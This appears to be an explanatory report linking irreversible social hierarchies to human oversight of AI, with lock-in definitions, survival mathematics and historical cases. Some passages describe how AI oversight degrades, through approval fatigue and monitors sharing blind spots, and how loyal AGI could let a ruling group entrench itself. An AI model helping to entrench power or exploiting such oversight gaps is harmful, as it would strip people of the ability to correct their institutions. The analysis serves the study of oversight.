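# Whether a Social Hierarchy Can Become Irreversible, and Whether Humans Can Keep Overseeing Complex Systems

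## What the two questions ask

Social stratification is the ranking of people into groups that stay unequal in wealth, status or power, with children partly inheriting their parents' place. Nearly every large society on record has had some form of it. Human oversight of machines is a much newer subject, concerning the people who monitor an automated system and can correct, stop or replace it when something goes wrong.

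The first of the two questions about the long-term future is whether a ranked society could reach a point after which it never changes, and how anyone would know. Because nobody can observe "never", in practice this question is about a very small chance of change over a stated period, whoever tries to bring the change about. The second question is whether people can keep meaningful oversight of systems driven by artificial intelligence (AI) as those systems grow more complex, and what they would have to understand to do so.

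### What could last

Before the Revolution of 1789, French law divided the king's subjects into three estates: the clergy, the nobility and everyone else. Nobles paid less tax, had the best claim on high posts in the army and the Church, and passed their rank to their children. A rich merchant could own far more than a poor country noble and still rank below him. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished between wealth, prestige and power to account for such cases. The three strongly influence each other, but a person can be high on one and low on another.

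Birth did not fully determine a person's position, even in France. In 1936 the anthropologist Ralph Linton introduced the terms still used for the two routes to a position. Ascribed status comes from qualities a person cannot control, such as parentage or sex, and achieved status comes from what the person does. Real societies mix the two, so in the definition above, children inherit their place only partly.

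The question of whether a social hierarchy could last forever can refer to its ranks, the families at the top, or the values that justify it. One of these can last while another changes. The French Crown sold offices that made the buyer a noble, so new families kept joining the nobility while the rank itself remained. Revolutionaries abolished hereditary titles in 1790, yet many old noble houses kept land and were still among the rich decades later. The traditional defence of the estates was that God had made some people to pray, some to fight and the rest to work. By the 1780s many educated people, including some nobles, had stopped believing this, but the privileges were still in force.

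The ranks, the families and the beliefs can each disappear while the others remain, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a study of family wealth across generations could find complete turnover in a society whose ranks had not changed. Arguments about advanced AI mostly concern values, specifically whether an institution could keep pursuing the same aims for an enormously long time, whoever or whatever staffs it.

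### The systems in question

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from very large collections of text and can therefore write, answer questions and produce computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training, data passes through layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Because no programmer writes the model's rules by hand, the people who built it can look at every number inside it and still be unable to explain a given answer, which is a large part of why oversight is hard. The report lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

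The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act by itself towards goals, using the tools it has. Many agents have a language model at their core. An agent can mistakenly delete a file or pay the wrong account, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer that somebody may or may not act on.

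In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. This definition follows *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how AI might make institutions extremely stable. Other writers use looser definitions, and some disagreements over whether AGI is close or already here are about what the word means. The cost condition matters because a machine that could do a police officer's job for a hundred times the salary would change much less than one that did it for the same money.

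### Three ways to oversee a machine

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. People monitor what the system does and intervene when they judge that something needs correcting. Most arrangements take one of three forms: a person approves each action before it happens, a person watches the system run and can step in, or an institution sets the rules beforehand and audits the results.

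Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, imagine a car that involves all of these. It changes lanes only after the driver confirms. It picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can overrule the choice. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can control the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance, perhaps within legal limits.

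Baum and Laux call the lane confirmation a gate and the power to overrule the route a switch. If the driver falls asleep, a car with a gate stays in its lane, while a car with only a switch takes whatever route it was going to take. An older scale of automation puts the two one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that this step looks like a small increase in machine authority but is a change in kind, because the human's inaction stops the computer at level 5 and lets it act at level 6.

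Audits work more slowly. Someone who reads last week's logs is usually too late to change last week's decisions, but can change the settings that will govern next week's. Gaube and colleagues give the example of hospital software that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist can correct the finding for one patient. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. A compliance officer who sees problems in patients' reports can order the hospital to have the model retrained. These slower reviews can catch problems that the first radiologist cannot, who may learn very little from a single misread scan about whether the software is getting worse.

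Much of the literature refers to a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", but these terms have no settled meanings. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used all three. In that document, a human in the loop intervenes in every decision, though it describes this as "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command considers the system's wider social and legal effects and can decide not to use it at all. The power to decide against using a system matters for the question about social hierarchy, because a society might supervise a machine carefully and still have lost the option of doing without it.

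People disagree about whether the first arrangement counts as oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" for every decision is a component of the process, and becomes an overseer only if they are also prepared and able to judge the process from outside. A clerk who approves everything never stops a bad decision. In ordinary usage, all three arrangements count as oversight, whether or not they are run well. There is a good case for the stricter view with AI agents, because they often ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face one request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a state known as approval fatigue.

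Practice seems to be moving away from step-by-step approval. Nearly all the professionals interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected a shift to people who supervise from outside. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and gradually remove them as confidence in the system grew. A participant from defence surveillance described an exception in that field, where national law makes a human responsible for any lethal decision, however capable the machine. These interviews show where some practitioners think practice is going, but not how fast. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same shift, which is that oversight can cover many more of a system's actions when it doesn't have to happen at the same time as them.

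Legislators have so far asked for more than one arrangement at once. In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or similar switch. For certain systems that identify people, the article also adds a gate that prevents anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. The duties apply from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for others.

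### Where the questions meet

People can undo a hierarchy only if somebody sees what is wrong with it and has the power to act. France had both in 1789. Thousands of people wrote down their grievances at the king's invitation, and in July soldiers of the French Guards joined the crowd that attacked the Bastille. Gaube and colleagues give nearly the same conditions for supervising a machine. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it.

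Both conditions could come to depend on AI systems that people do not understand. Suppose an official wants to know whether a welfare agency treats one district worse than another. The agency may decide claims with a model that nobody can explain, and the official may use a second model to review the agency's records because there are too many for a person to read. If the two models share a blind spot, the official will find nothing. Whole governments can be in this position. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, and most depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

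Rulers have always had to act through other people. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that institutions today can delegate tasks only to humans, whose goals often differ from those of whoever gives the orders. With AGI, an institution could hand every task its survival requires to artificial minds. If those minds were reliably loyal, the institution would no longer depend on people who might change sides, as the French Guards did. The essay presents this as feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The Panel gives a less specific warning about the nearer term, that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

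Either problem can also occur without the other. Hereditary orders lasted for centuries with no technology more advanced than writing, so a hierarchy can last without AI. And oversight can fail without making a hierarchy permanent. If the hospital's software and the radiologist both miss a haemorrhage, the patient suffers but the social order doesn't change. A much larger failure might well destabilize a hierarchy, since the people at the top would lose control of their systems along with everyone else.

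Successful oversight ensures that someone controls a system but doesn't determine who. A ruling group that understood its machines perfectly could use them to stay in power. The argument for extreme stability in *AGI and Lock-in* relies on AI that faithfully does what its institution wants, which is what many people who work on oversight are trying to achieve. *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that liberal democracy might need stable institutions to survive. A society's ability to correct itself therefore depends a good deal on whether the overseers answer to anyone outside the group that benefits.

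### What kinds of evidence there are

History contains real hierarchies with known endings, but no society with AGI. If the old orders fell partly because their soldiers and officials were human, they may be a poor guide to a hierarchy that could replace those people with AGI. Statistical studies of families provide quantitative evidence, but they cover a limited number of generations and are better at tracking the families who hold the ranks than the ranks themselves. Economic models can project a class division over any length of time, but only by leaving things out, possibly including the revolt or tax reform that would have ended the division.

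Arguments about future technology can cover situations that historical records cannot. They can show that something is possible, if their assumptions hold, but they are much weaker evidence of how probable it is.

Researchers can study oversight directly because people already oversee complex systems. In experiments, they can plant errors in a system's output and count how many the supervisors catch. This provides about the clearest evidence available, but the tasks are simplified and the studies are short. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on three months of work with fairly low-stakes tasks, a short period for studying whether supervisors lose their skills over a career. Researchers can also observe systems in everyday use, where the stakes are real and the supervisors are bored and busy. But these observations are limited to today's machines, and the records tend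 to omit errors that everyone missed.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some harms from AI now have solid empirical support, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The report calls the resulting problem for policymakers an evidence dilemma, because if they act early they may choose ineffective or harmful measures, and if they wait for conclusive evidence they leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same phrase and adds that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. With most policies, deciding late does harm that can still be repaired. A hierarchy that really could not be reversed would be an exception, and nobody could confirm that it was irreversible by waiting a few years.

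## How irreversibility is defined and measured

If waiting cannot show that a hierarchy is permanent, whether to call it permanent depends largely on what people mean by the word. Philosophers and economists have defined irreversibility in several ways, and their definitions give different results when a ruling group could change the order but never will.

In a hypothetical country, twelve families hold all the land and every public office. A council of the family heads can abolish the ranks at any time by a simple majority, and the soldiers would obey. But no member wants to, and the families raise their children to feel the same way. The rest of the population are farmers, who would like the ranks gone but have no votes and few weapons. Is this hierarchy irreversible?

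### Three definitions

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophes as events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. He says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes his definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

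Under this definition, whether the council's order is irreversible depends on who is trying to change it. The farmers find the ranks almost impossible to change, while the council could change them quickly. A single answer therefore requires specifying who would make the change. Ord's own classification of terrible civilisations shows how much people's positions within a system can vary. In some, nobody wants the system but people cannot coordinate to leave it. In others, a small group forces the system on everyone else. In a third type, most people want the system because they are mistaken about what they could have had.

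*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman) avoids Ord's definition for this reason. The paper adds that it is often hard to specify who has which options, for example when someone has created an agent to dislike certain changes. If engineers build a machine that will never want reform, it is unclear whether it is able to carry out reform.

Their own definition is that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather and the genes of future people as random. Ordinary people know much less than this observer and can be unsure what the observer would predict, so it makes sense to say that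 an order is "50% likely to be very stable".

Under this definition, the council's ability to end the ranks doesn't matter. The observer would see that the council won't do it, and would give the ranks a very high chance of lasting. The lock-in happened whenever this became predictable, perhaps when the twelve families won a civil war. One could also say that the order is stable against everything except the council's decisions.

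But suppose two countries have very stable constitutions. In one, a council wrote the constitution in a single afternoon, a week after a war, because its members were frightened. In the other, the whole population argued for two centuries before settling on one, and people would still change it if they found a good reason to. If the observer gives each constitution a 99% chance of lasting ten thousand years, the definition treats them alike. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this weakness.

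The definition cannot distinguish the two countries because it only uses the overall probability of each outcome. If somebody produced a strong argument against the constitution, however, the observer might give the deliberating country an 80% chance of changing and the frightened one a 1% chance. Using these conditional probabilities would repair the definition, but someone would have to decide what counts as a strong argument.

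The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards powerful people who could alter society but won't as one of the central cases of lock-in. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, but points out that it has no sharp line, because nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if three things are true of its effects:

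- They could easily not have occurred.
- They will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They predictably change the expected value of the future.

The families' victory in the civil war could satisfy all of these conditions. An event could also satisfy them even if society keeps changing afterward. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. Either country's system of government might later change dramatically, but the long-run prospects could still depend on which country became dominant.

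A hierarchy can also be irreversible without any lock-in event or path dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that agriculture led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy. If every farming society was bound to become ranked, the outcome was never uncertain, but the ranks might still be very hard to remove. Whether people can ever undo a hierarchy doesn't depend on whether their ancestors could have avoided it.

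The relevant measure is still the chance of change over a stated period, whoever attempts it. Each group's yearly chance of ending the order is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose the council has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of trying to abolish the ranks, and would certainly succeed. The farmers revolt about one year in ten, and each revolt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Each group then adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance, for a total of about 0.002%. Ord's definition gives different answers for the council and the farmers because it concerns the chance of success. The total is the figure needed to predict how long the ranks will last, but a reformer would also want the separate figures, because changing the council's mind takes very different work from arming the farmers.

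### The value of keeping options open

Economists have mostly studied irreversible decisions rather than irreversible societies. The founding works are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain future benefit with its expected value, or probability-weighted average. Henry showed that this leads people to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

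A two-period example with invented numbers shows why. A preserved forest is worth 30 in the first period. In the second period, it is worth 100 if biologists find a useful plant there and 20 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Clearing the forest for farmland brings 40 in the first period and 70 in the second, but nobody can restore the forest afterward.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
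|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 40 + 70 | 110 |
| Preserve in both periods | 30 + (half of 100 + half of 20) | 90 |
| Preserve now, clear later whatever the biologists find | 30 + 70 | 100 |
| Preserve now, decide after the biologists report | 30 + (half of 100 + half of 70) | 115 |

A planner who ignores the biologists would compare 110 with 100 and clear the forest. A planner who takes the coming report into account would wait, because waiting is worth 115. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) defines option value as the gain from being able to learn about the future benefits, given that nobody develops the land at first. Here it is 115 minus 100, or 15. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, clearing now and preserving forever, which gives 115 minus 110, or 5. The planner's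 decision is the same under both definitions.

Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is never negative in this model, because someone who waits can always ignore the new information and do what they would have done anyway. But option value can be zero. If the forest's future value were either 65 or 20, the planner would clear it in the next period whatever the biologists found, so their report would be worth nothing. Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting, and that the information has value only because they can still act on it.

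The size of option value varies in practice. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical example involving a wild relative of maize in the mountains of Mexico. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for developing the land and $0.763 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary problems, such as how to value a forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

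Option value helps explain what is wrong with the rash constitution. By fixing the ranks in an afternoon, the council gave up the benefit of anything people might learn later. The country that deliberated for two centuries can still use new information, even if it rarely needs to. Options also belong to particular people. The council can still change the ranks if its members learn something, but the farmers cannot act on what they learn.

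The comparison with forests has limits. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the amount people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land. With political institutions, people may have to live under an arrangement to find out what is wrong with it, so waiting may teach them little. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. Similarly, if a country spends ten years studying whether to limit the power of its richest families, those families may buy control of the army in the meantime.

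The prospect of learning also does not always favour caution when people can choose how far to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### Absorbing states

A Markov chain is a mathematical model of something that moves between a set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Suppose a society can be open, ranked or frozen, and that each step lasts a decade. The invented probabilities are:

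| State now | Open next decade | Ranked next decade | Frozen next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranked | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Frozen | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The frozen state is absorbing, which means the society can enter it but cannot leave. The other two states are temporary. An open period lasts ten decades on average and a ranked period lasts five. Since each ranked decade has a 1% chance of leading to the frozen state, the society spends an average of 100 decades in the ranked state before it freezes. Including time in the open state, the average time until the society freezes is 2,900 years if it starts ranked and 3,000 years if it starts open. If the probabilities never change, it will eventually freeze with probability 1.

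People living in this society might not notice when it froze. A frozen decade has the same ranks and the same families at the top as a ranked decade. The two differ only in what can happen afterwards, so a historian could not tell them apart from the ranks alone, even after studying one decade in great detail.

No real society is likely to have exactly a 0% chance of change. Soldiers can mutiny, and an asteroid could destroy the government. A more realistic model would give the frozen state a tiny chance of ending, which makes it possible to calculate how small that chance must be for the state to last a given time.

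### Survival and the hazard rate

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that an order which has lasted until now will end in the next year. If it is the same every year, the chance that the order lasts for *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The order has to survive every year, so its chance of lasting a given number of years is the product of its yearly chances of survival. With a yearly hazard of 1%, the chance of surviving one year is 0.99, and the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99. Half of such orders are gone after about 69 years, and 63% after a century.

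| Yearly hazard | Time until half have ended | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |
| 0.00007% | about 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order needs an annual hazard of about 0.00007%, roughly one fourteen-thousandth of a 1% hazard. For a 99% chance, the hazard would have to be about 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. An order that looks extremely secure over a human lifetime can therefore still have almost no chance of lasting on the timescales that writers about lock-in discuss.

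The constant hazard is an assumption. A regime may be most vulnerable in its first years, before it has an army it can trust, or it may weaken as its founders die. If the hazard changes, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival, which can be very different from the result under a constant hazard.

### Whether permanence is bound to come eventually

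*AGI and Lock-in* applies the same mathematics to entering a permanent state. If a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the probability that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000.

A small yearly chance of a permanent hierarchy doesn't make one nearly certain in the long run, because the society could enter a different permanent state first. If the yearly chance is 0.1% for a permanent hierarchy and 0.3% for a permanently secure democracy, the society will almost certainly enter one of them eventually, but the chance of it being the hierarchy is only 25%. Human extinction is also permanent, and it could come before either.

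The argument also requires the hierarchy to be permanent. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a very stable hierarchy and, once there, a 0.01% chance each year of leaving it. In the long run, the society would spend about 91% of its time in the hierarchy, but it would always leave eventually.

Another problem is that the yearly chance might decline. Suppose the chance of entering a permanent hierarchy is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and keeps halving. Then a society that lasts forever has only about a 19% chance of ever entering one. With a constant 10% per century, the chance would exceed 99% after 44 centuries.

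The chance has to decline fast enough to make this difference. If it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, always 10% divided by the century's number, the society still enters eventually with probability 1, although it takes around 50,000 years to reach even odds. Eventual entry is certain if the sum of the chances over all future centuries is infinite. If the sum is finite, and entry is not certain in any single century, the society has some chance of never entering.

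*AGI and Lock-in* replies that if many stable states are reasonably likely today and later become permanently very unlikely, this suggests that some minimal stabilisation has already happened. For example, a world that had permanently prevented dictatorship would have made at least one of its features stable. This seems right when the drop in likelihood is permanent and somebody has caused it. But the stable feature might be that society remains open to change, which is close to the opposite of a permanent hierarchy. The reply therefore supports the claim that something will become stable, but gives very little indication of what that will be.

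The hazard rate of an existing hierarchy can also decline. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time they find ways to make another 20 years very likely, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill gives no failure rates, but the outcome depends on them. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has about a 17% chance of completing 17 stages, which would take 1.3 million years. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So a regime could become permanent without ever being perfectly secure, if its risks shrank quickly enough. Whether any government could achieve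 this depends largely on AI.

### Assessing a particular hierarchy

Someone who wants to know whether a particular hierarchy is irreversible can go through the following steps:

1. Name the feature: the ranks, the families at the top or the values behind them. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as an ending. If the council lets rich farmers buy seats, one person may say that the hierarchy is over and another that it has recruited.
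2. Choose a period. A hazard of 0.1% gives a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.
3. List everyone who might change the order, and estimate how likely each is to try and to succeed. The list should include foreign powers and people who are not yet born. The council's grandchildren may want different things from the council.
4. Estimate the cost of reversal. The OECD chapter notes that there are many gradations of irreversibility, because a forest may grow back after farming and look much like the old one, but with different ecological features. A country might restore legal equality in a year and take generations to redistribute the land. High costs make people less likely to try, and some losses remain even if they succeed.
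5. Look for evidence about the hazard. This means finding comparable orders and counting how many years they lasted and how many ended, then asking whether the conditions are still similar.

A long history doesn't prove that a hierarchy is irreversible, though people are most tempted to treat it as proof at the fifth step. In 1788 the French estates had lasted for centuries, but they ended about a year later. One case doesn't prove much, but the mathematics of survival shows that the problem is general.

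Suppose a social order has lasted 1,000 years. Only about 1 in 23,000 orders with a constant hazard of 1% a year would last that long, so its hazard is very probably lower. But about nine in ten orders with a hazard of 0.01% a year would last that long, so its survival is very weak evidence that it is permanent rather than one of these. Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the order was permanent and a 99% chance that its hazard was 0.01% a year should raise the chance of permanence only to 1.1% after learning that it had lasted 1,000 years.

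If an order has lasted *n* years, a statistical rule of thumb is that observers can rule out yearly hazards above about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For 1,000 years, this limit is 0.3%, and half of all orders with that hazard would end within the next 231 years. Ruling out a hazard above 0.0000007 would take more than four million years of observation, and even that would not show that the hazard was zero.

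Studying many orders together provides more years of evidence, but it can make it look as if hierarchies become more secure with age when none of them do. If half the orders in a group have a constant annual hazard of 5% and half have a constant annual hazard of 0.1%, the average hazard in the first year is about 2.6%. After a century nearly all the fragile orders have ended, and the average among the survivors is about 0.13%.

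A case for permanence therefore also needs evidence from the third step. It has to explain why the council's descendants will never want reform, why the farmers will never win, and why nobody from outside will intervene, and show that these reasons will still hold after conditions change.

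## How long past social hierarchies lasted and what ended them

The history of other hierarchies helps us estimate how likely one is to end. Indian caste, Atlantic slavery, Russian serfdom, the Tokugawa status order in Japan and Soviet rule are well documented, and they differ in who maintained the ranks. They range in length from 74 years for Soviet rule to well over a thousand for caste, which hasn't ended.

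| Order | How people got their rank | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian caste | Birth | Families, caste councils, landowners, some rulers | At least 1,500 years, and continuing | A ban on untouchability in the 1950 constitution, with only partial effect |
| Atlantic slavery | Capture, or birth to an enslaved mother | Owners, patrols, courts, militias | Almost four centuries, until 1888 in Brazil | Revolution in Haiti, legislation in Britain and Brazil, civil war in the United States |
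| Russian serfdom | Birth | Landlords, village communes, the army | 212 years from the law code of 1649 | The tsar's decree of 1861, after a military defeat |
| Tokugawa status order | Birth, with some adoption and purchase | The shogun, domain lords, village headmen | 265 years, from 1603 to 1868 | Foreign threat, a short civil war, reform by samurai |
| Soviet rule | Party appointment, with some effect of birth | The Communist Party and the secret police | 74 years, from 1917 to 1991 | Reform from the top, a failed coup, secession |

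### Who held the ranks in place

A caste, in the everyday sense, is one of several thousand groups whose members marry each other and often share a traditional occupation. Ancient Indian texts rank people in four broad classes, but these rankings reflect how the writers thought people ought to live. Genetic evidence is a better guide to whom people actually married. When two populations mix, their early descendants carry long unbroken stretches of DNA from each side. These stretches get shorter with each generation, so researchers can use their length to estimate roughly when the populations mixed.

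*Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (Priya Moorjani and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to 73 groups and found that two ancestral populations had mixed between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago, in groups at both the top and the bottom of the hierarchy. Mixing then became rare. *Genomic Reconstruction of the History of Extant Populations of India* (Analabha Basu and colleagues, 2016) dated this change in several upper-caste groups to about 70 generations ago, or 1,575 years at 22.5 years per generation. Some barriers may be older. In *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018), the geneticist David Reich describes the Vysya of southern India, about five million people whose group has married almost entirely within itself for 2,000 to 3,000 years. He writes that if even 1% of each generation had come from outside, the genetic trace of the group's small founding population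 would have disappeared.

These dates are for the marriage barriers. The ranking could be younger or have changed several times, since two groups can refuse to intermarry for centuries while their relative standing changes. The historian Nicholas Dirks argues in *Castes of Mind* (2001) that British officials, who counted and classified castes for their censuses, made caste far more systematic than it had been.

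Caste outlasted the Gupta emperors, the Mughals and the British, probably because no government was ever its main enforcer. Families arranged marriages, and caste councils could bar anyone who broke the rules from shared meals and future matches, so a government could not end caste by dismissing its own officials. In a national survey of 2011–12, more than sixty years after India adopted its constitution, only about 5% of marriages were between people of different castes.

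Russian serfdom depended much more on the state. The law code of 1649 allowed landlords to reclaim runaway peasants however long ago they had fled. The usual justification was that peasants served the nobles so that the nobles could serve the tsar. Peter III released the nobles from compulsory service in 1762, but the peasants stayed bound for another 99 years. A huge revolt in the 1770s failed. After Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War, Alexander II told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. His 1861 decree freed about 23 million people but made them pay for their land in instalments over 49 years.

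Foreign pressure also came before the end of the Tokugawa order. While Japan was isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed the use of guns, an example *AGI and Lock-in* takes from Jared Diamond. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the rulers began to rearm. Samurai from the south-west overthrew the shogun in 1868, and within nine years their government had abolished the domains, drafted commoners into the army and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends. Many of these reformers had concluded that a hereditary warrior class couldn't defend the country against Western navies.

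In the Soviet Union, party committees filled the important posts from confidential lists, and the people on those lists had better flats and access to special shops, although official doctrine denied that the country had a ruling class. Birth also mattered, because until the mid-1970s most collective farmers lacked the internal passport they needed to move to a city, and their children grew up under the same restriction. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, hoping to save the system. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, soldiers did not attack the crowd defending the Russian parliament, and the union dissolved four months later.

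In all three countries, people near the top did much of the dismantling, and stronger or richer foreign rivals gave them a reason to. They resemble the council of twelve families in the earlier example, except that they changed their minds. A ruling group with no foreign rivals would not face this pressure.

### Whether abolition was bound to happen

Atlantic slavery is harder to explain this way, because Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while it was the leading naval power and one of the largest slave-trading nations. Historians disagree about whether economic change would have ended slavery anyway. If it would have, the chance of abolition rose each year of the nineteenth century, regardless of who campaigned for it. But if abolition depended on a movement that might never have formed, slavery could have lasted much longer.

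The classic economic account is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that the industrial economy then had less and less use for the sugar colonies. In his account, the colonies declined after the American Revolution, and manufacturers who wanted cheap sugar and free trade turned against the planters, who relied on protected prices.

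The argument can be made more broadly, without assuming that the colonies were failing. Industry created powerful groups with no stake in slavery, as well as towns full of people who could read, meet and sign petitions. Slavery had existed for most of recorded history, yet it ended throughout the Americas within 111 years, from Vermont's constitution of 1777 to Brazil's law of 1888. The governments that abolished it had different religions and political systems, which suggests a common cause.

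Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputes the claim of decline, with figures showing that Britain's slave colonies made up a larger share of its trade just before 1807 than they had before the American Revolution. Slavery was also very profitable in the United States, where the price of enslaved people was near its peak in 1860, just before the Civil War. Buyers are unlikely to have paid such prices if they expected slavery to end soon. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, 1999) estimates that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

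In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown makes the best case that abolition was contingent. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to prove one's virtue. Without the war, the planters of Virginia and Jamaica would have remained in one empire and could have resisted abolition together.

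The number of abolitions is also weaker evidence of a common economic cause than it looks, because abolitions influenced one another. Brazil stopped importing enslaved Africans in 1850, after British warships had entered its ports to seize slave ships. Resistance by enslaved people also affected the timing. The revolution in Haiti that began in 1791 frightened planters elsewhere, and a large rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831 came less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later.

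So the claim that slavery ended because it had become unprofitable fits the evidence poorly. The broader claim about industrial society is much harder to test, since nobody can observe an industrial world in which the British campaign never happened. German factories used millions of forced labourers during the Second World War. This shows that industry and coerced labour are compatible for at least a few years under a brutal government, but not that a stable industrial economy would have kept slavery for centuries.

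### Scheidel's argument about violence

Abolishing a hierarchy in law can leave wealth almost untouched. When Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, Parliament paid £20 million to British slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel concludes that four kinds of violent shock caused most of the large-scale reduction in material inequality: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal epidemics.

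Plague, mass war, communist revolution and state collapse have all narrowed the gap between rich and poor. Plague kills workers but leaves the land intact, so wages rise and rents fall. English labourers' real wages roughly doubled in the century after the Black Death. Mass war destroys capital and leads governments to tax the rich heavily. In Japan, the share of income going to the top 1% fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Communist revolutionaries seized property directly. When a state collapses, the rich lose the offices and protection on which their wealth depended. The poor have little to lose, so the gap narrows even if everyone is worse off.

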